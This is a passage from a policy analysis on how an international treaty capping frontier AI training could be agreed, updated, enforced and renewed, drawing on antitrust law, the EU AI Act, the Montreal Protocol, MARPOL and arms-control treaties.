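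The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple, which had joined only in July 2024, scored lowest, at 13%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry safety group, took the top six places. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, which a thief could copy to run the model elsewhere. The average there was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero.

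These scores measure public evidence of compliance, so they may be too low. Most of the commitments did not require companies to publish anything, and companies have good reasons to keep their security measures secret. Some of the 11 also build few models of their own. But a foreign government, like the researchers, could not distinguish a company that protected its weights in secret from one that did nothing.

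The Seoul commitments of May 2024 were easier to check. The 16 original signatories, later joined by four more, promised to publish safety frameworks by a summit in Paris in February 2025. Each company was to state which risks it would consider intolerable and what it would do if a model approached them. By the end of 2025, 12 of the 20 had published a framework. Elon Musk's xAI published only a draft in time for the summit and missed its own May 2025 deadline for the final version.

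Publication is also the easiest part of the promise to keep. The companies agreed not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below their own limits, and that commitment matters only when keeping it would mean giving up a product. In March 2025, Google publicly released Gemini 2.5 Pro several weeks before publishing a safety report on it. Sixty British parliamentarians later accused Google of breaking the Seoul commitments, but they had no power to enforce them.

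### What company leaders said in September 2026

On 12 September 2026, the heads of the leading US developers publicly supported slower development. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for it in an essay that morning, and the others replied over the next nine hours (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). Elon Musk wrote that "Dario is right", Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that "we need to pace the frontier", and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said the direction was correct but the details needed work.

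None of them had agreed on how much to slow down or who would check. Amodei also limited his own proposal, writing that democracies could slow down only by as much as their companies led China's, because otherwise Chinese projects would pull ahead. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that this lead was about six months. David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, and said if they did not, the appeal was a bid to shape regulation in their own favour.

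Altman and Amodei spoke at a UN Security Council meeting on 23 September. According to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026), Altman asked for common standards for measuring AI capabilities and a fast system for reporting incidents. Amodei proposed narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, along with common tests and ways for states to verify each other's commitments. These proposals would help a treaty's inspectors, but neither is reported to have offered to accept an international cap on training.

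Tony Oweke, a former adviser to Kenya's UN mission, said the companies had called for governments to act together but had "failed to show up in any meaningful ways" when the UN discussed AI (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?*). But he said this two days before the Security Council meeting, and staff from Anthropic, Google and Microsoft had already joined a commission run by the UN's telecommunications agency. Still, negotiators should treat the companies' September statements as conditional support. The statements make it easier for a US president to propose a treaty, but a company that supports slowing down in general can still oppose a particular cap.

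### What rivals may agree among themselves

Even if the main developers all want to slow down, competition law makes it risky for them to bypass the Senate and do it by contract. Section 1 of the US Sherman Act bans agreements in restraint of trade. Courts usually weigh an agreement's benefits to competition against its harms, but they treat a few kinds as illegal in themselves, without hearing any justification. These include agreements between competitors to limit output, and a joint pause has that form.

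*Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) argues that the legal risk depends on how firmly the companies commit. An earlier article, *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026), covers milder forms of cooperation.

| What the companies do | Risk under US competition law |
|---|---|
| Each decides alone to slow down | Low, because there is no agreement |
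| They test each other's models, share incident reports or write technical standards | Usually moderate or low, because courts would weigh benefits against harms |
| Each hires the same auditor, which can tell any of them to pause | Uncertain, because one company's failed test can still stop another's work |
| They promise each other to pause | High, because a court may treat it as a plain limit on output |

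A pause needs clear commitments, monitoring and penalties to work, but these are also the best evidence of an illegal agreement. Companies might not be able to defend the pause on safety grounds. In 1978 the Supreme Court refused to let an association of engineers defend its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would endanger the public. A company that lost an antitrust case could owe three times the damage it had caused.

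The first lawsuit came six days after the September statements. Four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), arguing that a coordinated slowdown would make their subscriptions less valuable (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). The plaintiffs must prove that the companies made an agreement, which may be hard if the evidence is four public statements with no dates or quantities. Amodei had asked the government for a "narrow waiver" covering some safety conversations. Altman replied that companies did not need to wait for one.

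An antitrust exemption would add another set of approvals. Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reports that senators tried to put a narrow exemption into the annual defence bill. Companies also approached Congress and regulators about a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown, but the administration called the bid "moat-digging", according to the headline of Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), doubted that the companies were sincere, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. State attorneys general can bring their own cases, and the law firm Wiley's *State Attorneys General Signal Enforcement Priorities for Competitor Collaborations* reports that the states opposed exceptions for particular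 industries.

Many competition lawyers are also wary of an antitrust exemption. Most of the experts consulted for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) rejected one but would welcome official guidance. One pointed to a long history of industries using safety as an excuse for standards that kept competitors out. According to FTC documents, the FTC and the Justice Department have asked for public comments on new guidance about cooperation between competitors. The companies could also ask the Justice Department to review a specific plan in advance. Miller thinks existing law already allows more joint safety work than the debate over an exemption suggests (*4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*).

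Competition law probably allows companies to share testing and incident reports, which a treaty could use. It is much less likely to allow a binding pause. Felstead prefers a statute that requires developers to stop when a model reaches specified capabilities, because companies that obey the law are not conspiring. The training cap would need a domestic law anyway, so a treaty would largely solve the competition problem without any extra approval.

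### How the EU's AI Act fell behind

Delays in naming regulators can also hold up rules that are already law. The EU's AI Act entered into force in August 2024 and gave each member state until 2 August 2025 to name the authorities that would enforce it. Denmark passed the necessary law in May, but most of the 27 governments missed the deadline. Germany's cabinet did not approve a draft law until February 2026, after an early election interrupted the work.

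The technical standards for the EU AI Act were later still. In May 2023, the European Commission asked two private standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write them by the end of April 2025. The standards were to explain in detail how companies could meet the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. By late 2025, the two bodies were aiming to finish at the end of 2026, about 20 months late.

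Companies can legally comply without these standards, so the standards bodies had no formal veto, but the missing standards gave companies a strong argument for delay. In July 2025, the heads of more than 40 European companies asked for a two-year pause. The Commission refused, but in November it proposed a postponement, citing the late standards and the missing authorities. The EU then moved the main high-risk rules from August 2026 to December 2027. It gave makers of products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices, until August 2028, a year later than planned.

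The rules for general-purpose models were delayed less. The Commission's AI Office supervises these models, so the rules did not depend on 27 national authorities. A code of practice explaining the rules appeared in July 2025, about ten weeks late, and the duties began on time that August. The comparison is somewhat unfair because the AI Office deals with a few dozen developers, while the high-risk rules cover thousands of products. But a treaty on frontier AI would also apply to only a few developers, so the AI Office's record is the better guide to how quickly the EU could carry it out.

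### Chemical makers, drug makers and DuPont

Governments sometimes give an industry a veto by refusing to sign an agreement without its support. The chemical industry used its influence to help the Chemical Weapons Convention. During the 1980s, manufacturers advised the negotiators and opened plants for trial inspections, and in 1989 industry representatives from many countries met governments in Canberra to support a ban. The resulting rules were practical for working factories. At most ordinary chemical plants, inspectors give five days' notice and finish within 24 hours, and the company can protect secrets unrelated to the treaty. The main US trade association then lobbied the Senate to ratify the convention, partly to protect its members' exports.

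US drug makers opposed the protocol to the Biological Weapons Convention that collapsed in 2001. They objected mainly to routine visits to plants where nobody suspected a violation. A sample of a microbe could reveal most of what made a product valuable, and a visit might damage a company's reputation even if inspectors found nothing. Their opposition was only one of several reasons the United States rejected the protocol.

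Like the drug makers, AI developers have trade secrets to lose, since someone who copied a model's weights would have the whole product. But some AI company leaders, unlike the drug makers, have asked for outside evaluators. Negotiators could test that offer early by holding trial inspections. Companies would learn what inspectors need to see, and governments would get evidence about which secrets, if any, are at risk.

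A company's position can also change quickly. DuPont was the world's largest maker of CFCs, the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. In 1975 it promised to stop making them if reliable evidence showed they were harmful. It opposed regulation in the early 1980s, but by 1986 it supported international limits. On 4 March 1988, its chairman refused a request from three senators to end production. Less than three weeks later, after a scientific panel reported ozone losses over much of the northern hemisphere, DuPont announced it would stop.

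Besides the new evidence, DuPont had commercial reasons to support an international limit on CFCs. It expected to sell replacements, and the limit would bind its competitors too. An AI developer under a training cap could keep selling its existing models but would have no such replacement to sell. A promise that competitors will face the same limit is therefore probably the stronger incentive for AI companies, and it is the one Amodei asked for when he made slowing down depend on China.

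### Needing fewer approvals

If a limit depends on voluntary promises from five developers, and each independently has a 90% chance of keeping its promise, the chance that all five do is 59%. If one company breaks its promise, the others may follow to avoid falling behind. A legal duty does not depend on each company's consent. Since January 2026, for example, California has required the largest developers to publish safety frameworks, which had been voluntary under the Seoul commitments, and it can fine developers that do not follow their own frameworks. Meta refused to sign the EU's 2025 code of practice but still has to obey the AI Act.

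Some companies want such duties. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, complained in June 2026 that political institutions move far too slowly for AI. He asked for mandatory tests of risks such as cyberattacks and loss of control, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). The article predicted that critics would accuse Anthropic of trying to lock in its own dominance. Legislators can reduce the risk of such dominance by applying the duties only above a compute threshold that small companies will not reach.

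Each party should also put one regulator in charge. If 27 national authorities must all be ready on a given date, and each independently has a 95% chance of being ready, the chance that all of them will be is 25%. The Chemical Weapons Convention requires each member to name a single national authority to deal with inspectors and other governments. But a weak or captured lead regulator would leave all of that party's companies unsupervised, so other parties need a right to inspect those companies themselves.

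Inspection terms are easier to settle before anyone has been accused of cheating. The agreement or its annexes can specify which rooms, records and code inspectors may see, how inspectors must protect secrets, and what happens if the two sides disagree. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a state facing a short-notice inspection can dispute the area to be inspected and limit what inspectors see there, but it must let them inside within 108 hours of their arrival in the country. No member has ever requested such an inspection, so nobody knows whether a government under suspicion would meet the deadline. An AI treaty might need a shorter deadline, because a company could delete records or move its work to another data centre in far less than 108 hours.

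Finally, a deadline can stop a regulator from blocking a step by doing nothing. In the United States, a company may begin testing a new drug on people 30 days after applying unless the Food and Drug Administration objects. Suppose a regulator's answers take six months on average and follow an exponential distribution. If silence counts as approval after three months, the average wait falls to:

6 × (1 − e^(−3/6)) = 2.4 months

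Ten such approvals in sequence would take about 24 months instead of 60. The saving would be smaller if overworked officials refused applications just to meet the deadline.

Treating silence as approval suits registrations, visas for inspectors and routine visits, where the main danger is that officials fail to act. It would be a bad rule for large training runs, because a developer could start a dangerous one if the regulator was too short of staff to respond.

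## Keeping the rules current without a new round of ratification

Letting silence count as approval can also speed up changes to a treaty's own rules, and an AI treaty would need such changes often because training methods keep improving. In 2024, researchers at Epoch AI and elsewhere estimated that the computation needed for a given level of performance in language models had halved about every eight months since 2012. It may be falling faster now, but even at the estimated rate, within eight months developers could stay under a cap of 10^24 FLOP and train a model that would have needed twice that much computation when the treaty was signed. After 20 months, the time the EU took to ratify the AI convention, they could train one that would have needed nearly six times as much.

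Scher and colleagues would restrict research into better training methods, but they expect some progress anyway. They set their cap low partly to leave a margin for that progress.

If every change to the three-party training cap were an ordinary amendment, each could need all 22 clearances again. By the earlier estimates, the chance of getting all 22 is between 0.32 and 0.70, so the chance of three successful updates in a row would be between 0.03 and 0.34. If domestic laws referred to the treaty's current threshold instead of stating a number, an update would need fewer clearances. Budgets and renewals would still need their own approvals.

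### Two ways to change the Montreal Protocol

The *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987) has one procedure for changing existing limits and another for adding new ones. Members can use an "adjustment" to tighten the schedule for a chemical already on the treaty's list. The secretariat must circulate the proposal at least six months before the members meet, and they must first try to reach consensus. If they fail, two-thirds of the members voting can adopt it, including a majority of the developing countries voting and a majority of the others voting.

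An adjustment normally binds all members, even those that voted against it, six months after they receive official notice of it, and no parliament has to ratify it. Sending the notice also takes time. Members adopted several adjustments on 7 December 1995, and the United Nations' *Adoption of Adjustments* (1996) said they would take effect eight months later, on 5 August 1996.

Adjustments have made the treaty much stricter. The 1987 text required industrial countries to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the century. In 1990 members agreed to end it by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the date to 1996. In 2007 they used the same procedure to bring forward the phase-out of HCFCs, a less harmful substitute, by about ten years (Ozone Secretariat, *Adjustments agreed in 2007 in Montreal*, 2007). Members have never had to vote on an adjustment, but the possibility of a vote probably discourages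 a single country from holding out.

Adding a new chemical to the protocol requires an amendment, which binds only the states that ratify it. In October 2016, members adopted the Kigali Amendment to reduce HFCs, chemicals used in refrigerators and air conditioners that warm the climate but do not damage the ozone layer. According to the Ozone Secretariat's *Ratification of the Kigali Amendment* (2017), the amendment needed 20 ratifications and could enter into force on 1 January 2019 at the earliest. It had enough ratifications by November 2017, but China and India did not join until 2021, and the United States did not join until October 2022. After nine years, 169 of the protocol's 198 members had ratified it, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Status of ratification, acceptance or approval of the Kigali Amendment* (2025).

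Slow ratification leaves members with different duties. By November 2011, 196 states had ratified the Montreal Protocol's 1990 amendment, but only 171 had ratified the one from 1999, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision IX/1* (2011). The Kigali Amendment reduces this problem by letting governments apply its limits provisionally, as Spain did almost 17 months before it ratified, and by requiring members, from 2033, to ban trade in HFCs with states that have not joined.

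In an AI treaty with the same two procedures, members could use an adjustment to lower an existing cap on training, but they would need an amendment to limit something new, such as the computation used to run models after training. Negotiators could avoid some later ratifications by including several kinds of limit from the start, even if some were too high to affect anyone at first. However, a longer list would give legislatures more to object to.

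Domestic law also has to keep up with changes to a treaty. Since 1990, the US Clean Air Act has required the Environmental Protection Agency to speed up its phase-out of a chemical if the Montreal Protocol's members speed up theirs, so Congress does not need to pass a new law each time. Without this requirement, an adjustment might bind the United States but not its companies. In 2006 a federal appeals court held that the members' later decisions about methyl bromide, an ozone-depleting pesticide, were not law that US courts could enforce.

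### Tacit acceptance in shipping

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency that regulates shipping, developed tacit acceptance because governments were slow to approve amendments. Its main safety treaty used to require two-thirds of the members to accept each amendment, and none of the amendments adopted between 1966 and 1973 took effect.

Under MARPOL, the IMO's treaty on pollution from ships, silence now counts as acceptance of changes to the technical annexes. Two-thirds of the parties voting must first adopt a change. It is then accepted after a set period of at least ten months, unless objections come from a third of the parties or from parties whose fleets make up half the world's shipping tonnage. It takes effect six months after acceptance, which is at least 16 months after adoption. A state that objects in time is not bound by the change, even if there are too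 few objectors to stop it.

Suppose a treaty has 100 members, of which 20 strongly support a change, ten oppose it and 70 do not care enough to act. If the change needs 67 acceptances, it gets 20 and fails. Under tacit acceptance, the change would take effect unless 34 members objected, so it would pass with only ten objections.

Tacit acceptance can work even for expensive rules. In October 2008 the IMO adopted much lower limits on sulphur in ships' fuel, which took effect from July 2010 and became stricter in stages until 2020.

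Tacit acceptance has not yet worked for the Net-Zero Framework, a plan to cut greenhouse gases from ships, which produce about 3% of the world's emissions. Ships that missed targets for cleaner fuel would have to buy "remedial units", and the money would go into a fund to help developing countries make their shipping cleaner. IMO members approved the draft in April 2025 by 63 votes to 16. They planned to adopt it that October, and tacit acceptance would then have brought it into force in 2027.

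The US merchant fleet is less than 1% of world tonnage, so the United States could not have stopped the framework alone after adoption. It concentrated on preventing adoption instead. A week before the October meeting, three members of President Trump's cabinet threatened port bans and extra fees for the ships of governments that supported the framework, visa restrictions for their crews, and sanctions on their officials. *Marine environment protection committee*, a summary by the ship certifier Bureau Veritas, reports that the use of tacit acceptance was also questioned. MARPOL allows members to require explicit acceptance by two-thirds of the parties instead, so governments that did not respond would again have counted as refusing.

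Saudi Arabia reportedly proposed adjourning the meeting for a year, and the motion passed by 57 votes to 49, according to *Discussions on adoption of Net-Zero Framework adjourned to 2026* (2025). Adjournment needed only a simple majority, but a vote to adopt the framework would probably have failed too, because 36 of those 106 votes could have blocked it. According to DieselNet's *IMO’s MEPC adjourns discussion on net-zero shipping for one year* (2025), the United States probably influenced the result. It is hard to say how many votes the threats changed, but the framework's supporters had 14 fewer votes than in April.

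In spring 2026, members reopened the draft to new proposals and set aside 4 December for a possible vote (IMO, *Marine Environment Protection Committee “back on track” towards consensus*, 2026). The framework remained largely intact after another round of talks in September (Schuler, *IMO Net-Zero Framework Holds Ground After Latest Round of Climate Talks*, 2026). But a working group in November ended without an agreed text. Several delegations argued that MARPOL's annex on air pollution could not be used to impose mandatory payments (Ship & Bunker, *No Net-Zero Framework Vote This Week*, 2026). The IMO then reassigned the day reserved for the vote to its regular committee meeting.

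That meeting ended with an outline for a new, weaker text. Carbon Brief's *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (2026) explains that the outline replaces the framework's two sets of fuel targets with a single set, which would split in two at an unspecified later date. Companies could also invest in cleaner shipping projects, perhaps at a profit, instead of paying into the fund. *Global shipping emissions talks face hurdles as industry seeks regulatory certainty* (Gao, 2026) reports that the new rules would start in 2029 and ships would have to comply from 2030. Negotiations resume in April 2027.

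Arsenio Dominguez, the IMO's secretary-general, defended the decision not to vote, saying that forcing a vote could make it harder to agree on the guidelines and certification rules that would have to follow. His concern is reasonable, but the delay also rewarded the opponents. The World Resources Institute's *Another Delay at IMO Leaves Shipping Industry Without the Certainty It Needs* (2026) notes that most countries still supported the framework's core design.

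Tacit acceptance would have spared the framework about a hundred separate acceptances, but it made the adoption vote decisive. Opponents had to win over a few dozen delegations in one week, and a government with enough economic power could do that. The sulphur limits were also expensive, but they passed, and US support for them explains the different outcome better than cost does. For an AI treaty, tacit acceptance would therefore help most with updates that governments neglect, and much less with changes that the United States or China actively opposed.

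### Delegating the threshold to a technical body

Scher and colleagues would avoid a vote of all members on most updates. Under their draft, a technical body would propose changes to definitions and safeguards, including the compute thresholds. The body would test models trained under its supervision to see what a given amount of computation could produce. If models became more capable at the same scale, it could lower the thresholds. It could also reduce the number of chips an owner may keep outside monitored data centres, initially the equivalent of 16 H100s.

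The body's head can also make emergency changes, which lapse after 30 days without the council's approval. Suppose the head halves the training cap on 1 March because a new method makes smaller training runs dangerous. If the United States or China vetoes the change, or fails to decide by the end of the month, the old cap returns. Ordinary changes seem to stand unless a council member vetoes them, since the draft gives members a veto over the technical body's decisions but does not clearly require them to approve each one. Negotiators would need to settle that point, because it determines whether an ordinary change stands when the council does not act.

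Thirty days may also be too short for two governments to examine a disputed technical finding. A developer could postpone its training run and hope that the emergency cap lapses. The draft does not stop the head from issuing the same change again. Reissuing it would solve that problem but make a temporary power permanent. A compromise would be to allow one renewal, giving the council 60 days in all.

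The table compares these procedures, using the estimate that the computation needed for a given performance halves every eight months. The last column shows how much more computation a model at the old cap would have needed when the change was adopted.

| Procedure | Whom the change binds | Time from adoption to effect | Loosening of the old cap in that time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency change in the MIRI draft | All members, for 30 days | None | None |
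| Montreal adjustment (1995 example) | All members | 8 months | 2 times |
| MARPOL tacit acceptance | All parties except those that object | At least 16 months | At least 4 times |
| Montreal amendment (Kigali) | Only states that ratify | 26 months | About 10 times |

### Rules that are easy to loosen

A procedure that makes rules easy to tighten may also make them easy to loosen. The Montreal Protocol's members have used theirs to do both. Industrial countries were due to stop using methyl bromide in 2005, but the members granted exemptions for uses with no good substitute. The United States' exemption for 2005 equaled more than a third of its 1991 use. Under the MIRI draft, the technical body could also allow training above the cap for purposes it considered safe, such as medical technology and self-driving vehicles, but either council member could veto such an exemption.

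Scher and colleagues rely on the council's consensus rule to resist pressure for looser limits. That rule makes the number in the treaty hard to change, but a fixed number becomes less restrictive every year, so deadlock favours the country that wants weaker limits.

One answer is to make the rules easier to tighten than to loosen. In a three-member council, two votes could be enough to lower the cap, while raising it would require all three. If each member independently supported half of all proposals, half of the proposals to lower the cap would pass, but only one in eight proposals to raise it would. The United States and China would probably reject this rule, since the EU and either one of them could outvote the other on a matter of national security.

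The Montreal Protocol's early voting rule suggests how to reassure powerful states. At first, the two-thirds majority for an adjustment had to represent at least half of the members' consumption of the chemicals, so the largest users could block one by acting together. Amendment text published by the Ozone Secretariat shows that in 1990 the members agreed to replace this requirement with separate majorities of developing and other countries. The new rule protected both groups. With a two-thirds majority alone, developing countries could eventually have outvoted all the others, because they now make up about three-quarters of the members.

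Negotiators could also limit a technical body's discretion by having legislatures ratify a range, such as 10^23 to 10^24 FLOP, within which the body could set the cap. Senators would then know the strictest limit they were accepting. But if the cap halved every eight months, a tenfold range would be used up in about 27 months, and a hundredfold range in less than four and a half years.

An agreement could also lower the cap automatically on a schedule, as the Montreal Protocol did for CFCs. The cap might halve every eight months unless the United States and China both agreed to stop the reductions. It would then keep falling without new approvals, even if the two countries were deadlocked. But the schedule could be wrong. If progress slowed, the cap would eventually ban harmless work, and either country could refuse to correct it or demand something in return.

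Smaller states have more reason to worry about the MIRI draft. The council can amend the treaty for all members as soon as the United States and China agree. Other members can recommend changes, but the council does not have to adopt them. A country such as India might refuse to join on those terms. A right to object like MARPOL's would reassure it, but companies could then move their training to a country that had objected. Negotiators could instead let smaller members object to new administrative duties while keeping the training cap the same for everyone.

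### Leaving and renewing

A government that cannot change a treaty may leave it or let it expire. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, surveyed eight agreements on arms control and the environment, counting the ozone convention and its Montreal Protocol as one. None set specific conditions for ending the whole treaty once it had achieved its purpose. Their termination provisions mainly covered early withdrawal by individual states. The required notice ranged from three months in the Biological Weapons Convention to two years in the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922.

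Finke proposes that a limit on frontier AI last five years. During that time, a new organisation would work out when the limit could safely be relaxed, considering the risks of rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and serious harm to society. If the parties could not agree on its conditions after five years, they could extend the treaty for two more years or end it. A party could withdraw earlier in extraordinary circumstances, with four months' notice.

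Finke bases the four months on how quickly a country outside the treaty could catch up. If that country bought enough chips for a training run at the cap and started building a data centre, members could leave in time to stay ahead, because the fastest such project so far took about four months. He would not include a right to withdraw if every country capable of frontier development had joined.

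Scher and colleagues propose 12 months' notice because they are more worried about the country that leaves. During that time, it would have to give up its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment or make them unusable. Four months might not be enough to do this, or for the remaining members to respond if the departing country had secretly prepared a large training run. But a government that had decided to race would have little reason to hand over its chips, however long the notice period. Scher and colleagues mention a stronger safeguard: the United States and China could each have the ability to permanently shut down the other's chip clusters. That would make withdrawal much less attractive, but it would also make joining harder to accept.

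A treaty with a fixed term needs new approvals to continue. If two countries must both renew a treaty every five years, and each has an independent 0.9 chance of doing so each time, the treaty has a 0.66 chance of lasting 15 years. Developers may also prepare to expand as soon as the treaty expires, as Finke points out. But a government may accept a strict limit more readily if it knows when the limit will end. An unlimited term doesn't guarantee that a treaty will last, either. The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty had one, and the United States withdrew in 2002.

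New START, the last treaty limiting US and Russian nuclear arsenals, ran for 15 years. It entered into force in February 2011 for ten years and allowed one extension of up to five. The Senate had approved that option along with the rest of the treaty, so President Biden could agree to the extension in 2021 without another Senate vote. Russia's parliament approved it in a day, and the two countries completed it two days before the treaty would have expired.

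Russia suspended its participation in New START in 2023 but said it would keep to the treaty's limits on warheads and launchers. In September 2025 President Putin offered to observe those limits for a year after the treaty expired if the United States did the same. President Trump said this sounded like a good idea, but the two governments had made no formal agreement by the time the treaty expired on 5 February 2026. The treaty's text did not allow a second extension, so a binding replacement would have needed a new agreement, probably with the consent of two-thirds of the Senate.

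An AI treaty could allow repeated extensions, or continue automatically unless a party objected by a set date. Either provision would keep the treaty from ending merely because two governments had run out of time. The Senate might insist on voting again after some years, but it could approve several renewals in advance.

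## Estimating whether the finished agreement would work

A treaty can stay in force for decades without changing what anyone does. Suppose the United States and China ratify a training cap ten times larger than any run their companies plan. Inspectors would find no violations, and every run would go ahead as planned. A full estimate therefore needs to include not only the probability that the treaty enters into force, but also the probability that the parties carry it out and the probability that doing so restrains frontier AI.

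### What treaties have changed

In 2022 Steven Hoffman, a professor of global health and law, and his co-authors published a meta-analysis in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* that pooled the results of earlier studies of treaties' effects. His team searched 24,096 records and found 224 studies that quantified a treaty's effects, according to Hoffman's summary in Democracy Without Borders' *Most existing international treaties do not work, study concludes*. Only about 82 of those studies gave enough detail to combine, one of the researchers told Nautilus, and the analysis covered 53 treaties.

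Treaties on trade and finance consistently had the effects governments intended. Those on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime matters and security had no measurable effect on average, and some may have done harm. Poirier and Hoffman, in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, single out the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child, which the pooled studies linked to more child labour. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), which contains little about children, was linked to less. Poirier and Hoffman suggest that repressive governments may join treaties like the Convention for diplomatic credit, knowing that little will happen if they break them.

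The team also compared four design features in treaties outside trade and finance. Treaties with enforcement, such as financial sanctions or expulsion from the treaty's bodies, did better. Procedures for complaints, oversight and transparency made no clear difference. Poirier and Hoffman conclude that, except in trade and finance, future treaties without enforcement are unlikely to be worth the effort.

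That conclusion is probably too strong. More than 250,000 treaties exist, and researchers can study only those whose effects they can measure. Governments that accept enforcement may also be more committed from the start, which would make enforcement look more effective than it is. But a training cap would be closest to a security treaty, so its supporters can't assume it would work once in force. The results are also discouraging for agreements limited to incident reports and expert panels.

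The studies found the largest effects when they measured from a treaty's signing, much smaller effects from ratification, and none from entry into force. Hoffman explains that treaties work mainly by changing what governments expect of each other, which happens during negotiation and signing. Some governments may also change their policies before they ratify, leaving little change to detect afterward. A training cap would probably not work this way, because neither the United States nor China would act on a signature alone.

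### High compliance and shallow duties

States usually keep their treaties, even with little enforcement, and many scholars have found this reassuring. But the record may reflect which treaties states choose to make, since they seldom spend years negotiating one that they expect to break. *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1996) illustrates the problem with a school board member who wants to know whether orchestras need rehearsals. Her district has cut rehearsals by 75%, yet its orchestras make no more mistakes than those in a neighbouring district. She concludes that rehearsals are useless, but the orchestras may have switched to easier music.

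Downs and colleagues judge a treaty's depth by how much it changes what states would have done without it, and by that standard some well-known arms agreements were shallow. SALT I froze land-based missile launchers at existing levels but let the Soviet Union finish those it was already building. SALT II would have let the number of nuclear weapons grow by 50% to 70%.

Their explanation uses a model of two countries that both start with tariffs of 100%. Both gain if both cut tariffs, but each gains more by cheating, and deeper cuts increase the temptation to cheat faster than they increase the benefits of cooperating. Each country deters the other by threatening to restore its own tariffs for a time. Threatening two periods of punishment is enough to protect a cut of 5%, but even the threat of permanent punishment cannot protect a cut deeper than about 37%.

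Those numbers depend on the model's assumptions, but the reasoning applies to a training cap. If China cheated, the United States could punish it by resuming large training runs, but that threat would deter China only if the punishment would hurt it at least as much as the cheating had helped it. A few months of secret training might give a country a lead that lasted for years. Inspectors would therefore have to catch a violation early, before the country had gained much from it.

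Detecting violations doesn't help if nobody responds to them. Under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, Japan built a cruiser 20% larger than it had announced. The United States missed most of Japan's violations, and domestic politics discouraged it from acting on those it knew about.

Under the GATT, an accused country could veto both the ruling against it and the penalty, and members used sanctions only once. Under its successor, the World Trade Organization, rulings and penalties took effect unless every member agreed to reject them. But appointing appeal judges still required consensus, and by December 2019 the United States had blocked so many appointments that the appeals body stopped working. A government that lost a case could then stall by filing an appeal that no one could hear. MIRI's draft AI treaty would give the United States and China the kind of veto that made GATT penalties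 rare.

Some deep agreements have worked with little enforcement. The first START treaty cut US and Soviet strategic warheads by about 40%, although Downs and colleagues doubt how much of this the treaty caused, since the Soviet Union was collapsing. They also argued that the Montreal Protocol mostly recorded cuts that countries would have made anyway. That judgement looks weaker now, because members have repeatedly tightened the limits since. But the protocol's restrictions on trade with non-members are a form of enforcement, so its success fits their main argument.

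### Whether wide membership costs depth

Poirier and Hoffman report that treaties seem to have less effect when more countries negotiate them. They suspect that consensus talks weaken the text a little each time negotiators have to accommodate another position. But they call this evidence only suggestive, and the effect of the number of countries is hard to separate from the effect of the treaty's subject. Treaties negotiated through economic organisations had measurable effects and those negotiated through UN agencies did not, but this may be only because economic organisations mostly deal with trade and finance.

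In 2013, Thomas Bernauer and colleagues also tested this trade-off by studying whether demanding terms deterred countries from joining more than 200 global environmental treaties. They found that specific obligations deterred countries, monitoring and enforcement did not, and offers of assistance attracted members. Negotiators who want more countries to join an AI treaty may therefore do better to offer help with its costs than to give up inspections or penalties. The findings give less reason for optimism about the United States and China, because the cap is a very specific obligation and would burden those two countries the most.

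### What vetoes can add

A promise can be more credible when it needs an approval that is hard to get. Lupu (2015), in *Legislative Veto Players and the Effects of International Human Rights Agreements*, found that human rights agreements improve governments' conduct more in countries whose legislatures have more veto players. Governments rarely enforce these agreements against each other, because a government can't punish another's abuses by mistreating its own citizens. But a government that wants repressive new laws may need legislators to pass them, and a treaty gives those legislators another reason to refuse. This finding is compatible with the meta-analysis, because an effect that depends on strong legislatures could disappear in an average across all countries.

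Vetoes may also make agreements last longer. Julian Nyarko, a legal scholar, found in 2019 that US agreements approved as treaties outlast congressional-executive agreements. The training cap would need two fewer approvals as a congressional-executive agreement, but it might not last as long. But presidents may choose the treaty form for agreements they already expect to last, in which case the Senate's vote is not the cause of their durability.

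An extra veto could be worth having if it makes a country less likely to leave a treaty. Suppose a country can join with one approval, which has a 0.7 chance, and there is a 20% chance each year that its leader abandons the treaty. The chance that it is a member after ten years is 0.7 × 0.8^10, or 0.08. Now suppose a second actor must also agree, both to join and to leave. If that actor's approval also has a 0.7 chance, and its veto cuts the yearly risk of leaving to 5%, the chance of membership after ten years is 0.49 × 0.95^10, or 0.29. The extra veto makes membership less likely for the first two years and more likely after that.

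The benefit in this example comes entirely from the veto over leaving, which the US Senate has lacked in practice. Congress can change this by statute. In 2023 it barred the president from leaving NATO without the approval of two-thirds of the Senate or an act of Congress, although no court has tested that law. Congress could put a similar clause in the domestic law for a training cap. That domestic law would also stay in force until Congress repealed it, so leaving the treaty would not automatically free American companies from the cap.

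China cannot offer the same reassurance, because its Standing Committee follows the Party's leaders. The United States would have to rely on inspections and the threat of resuming its own training.

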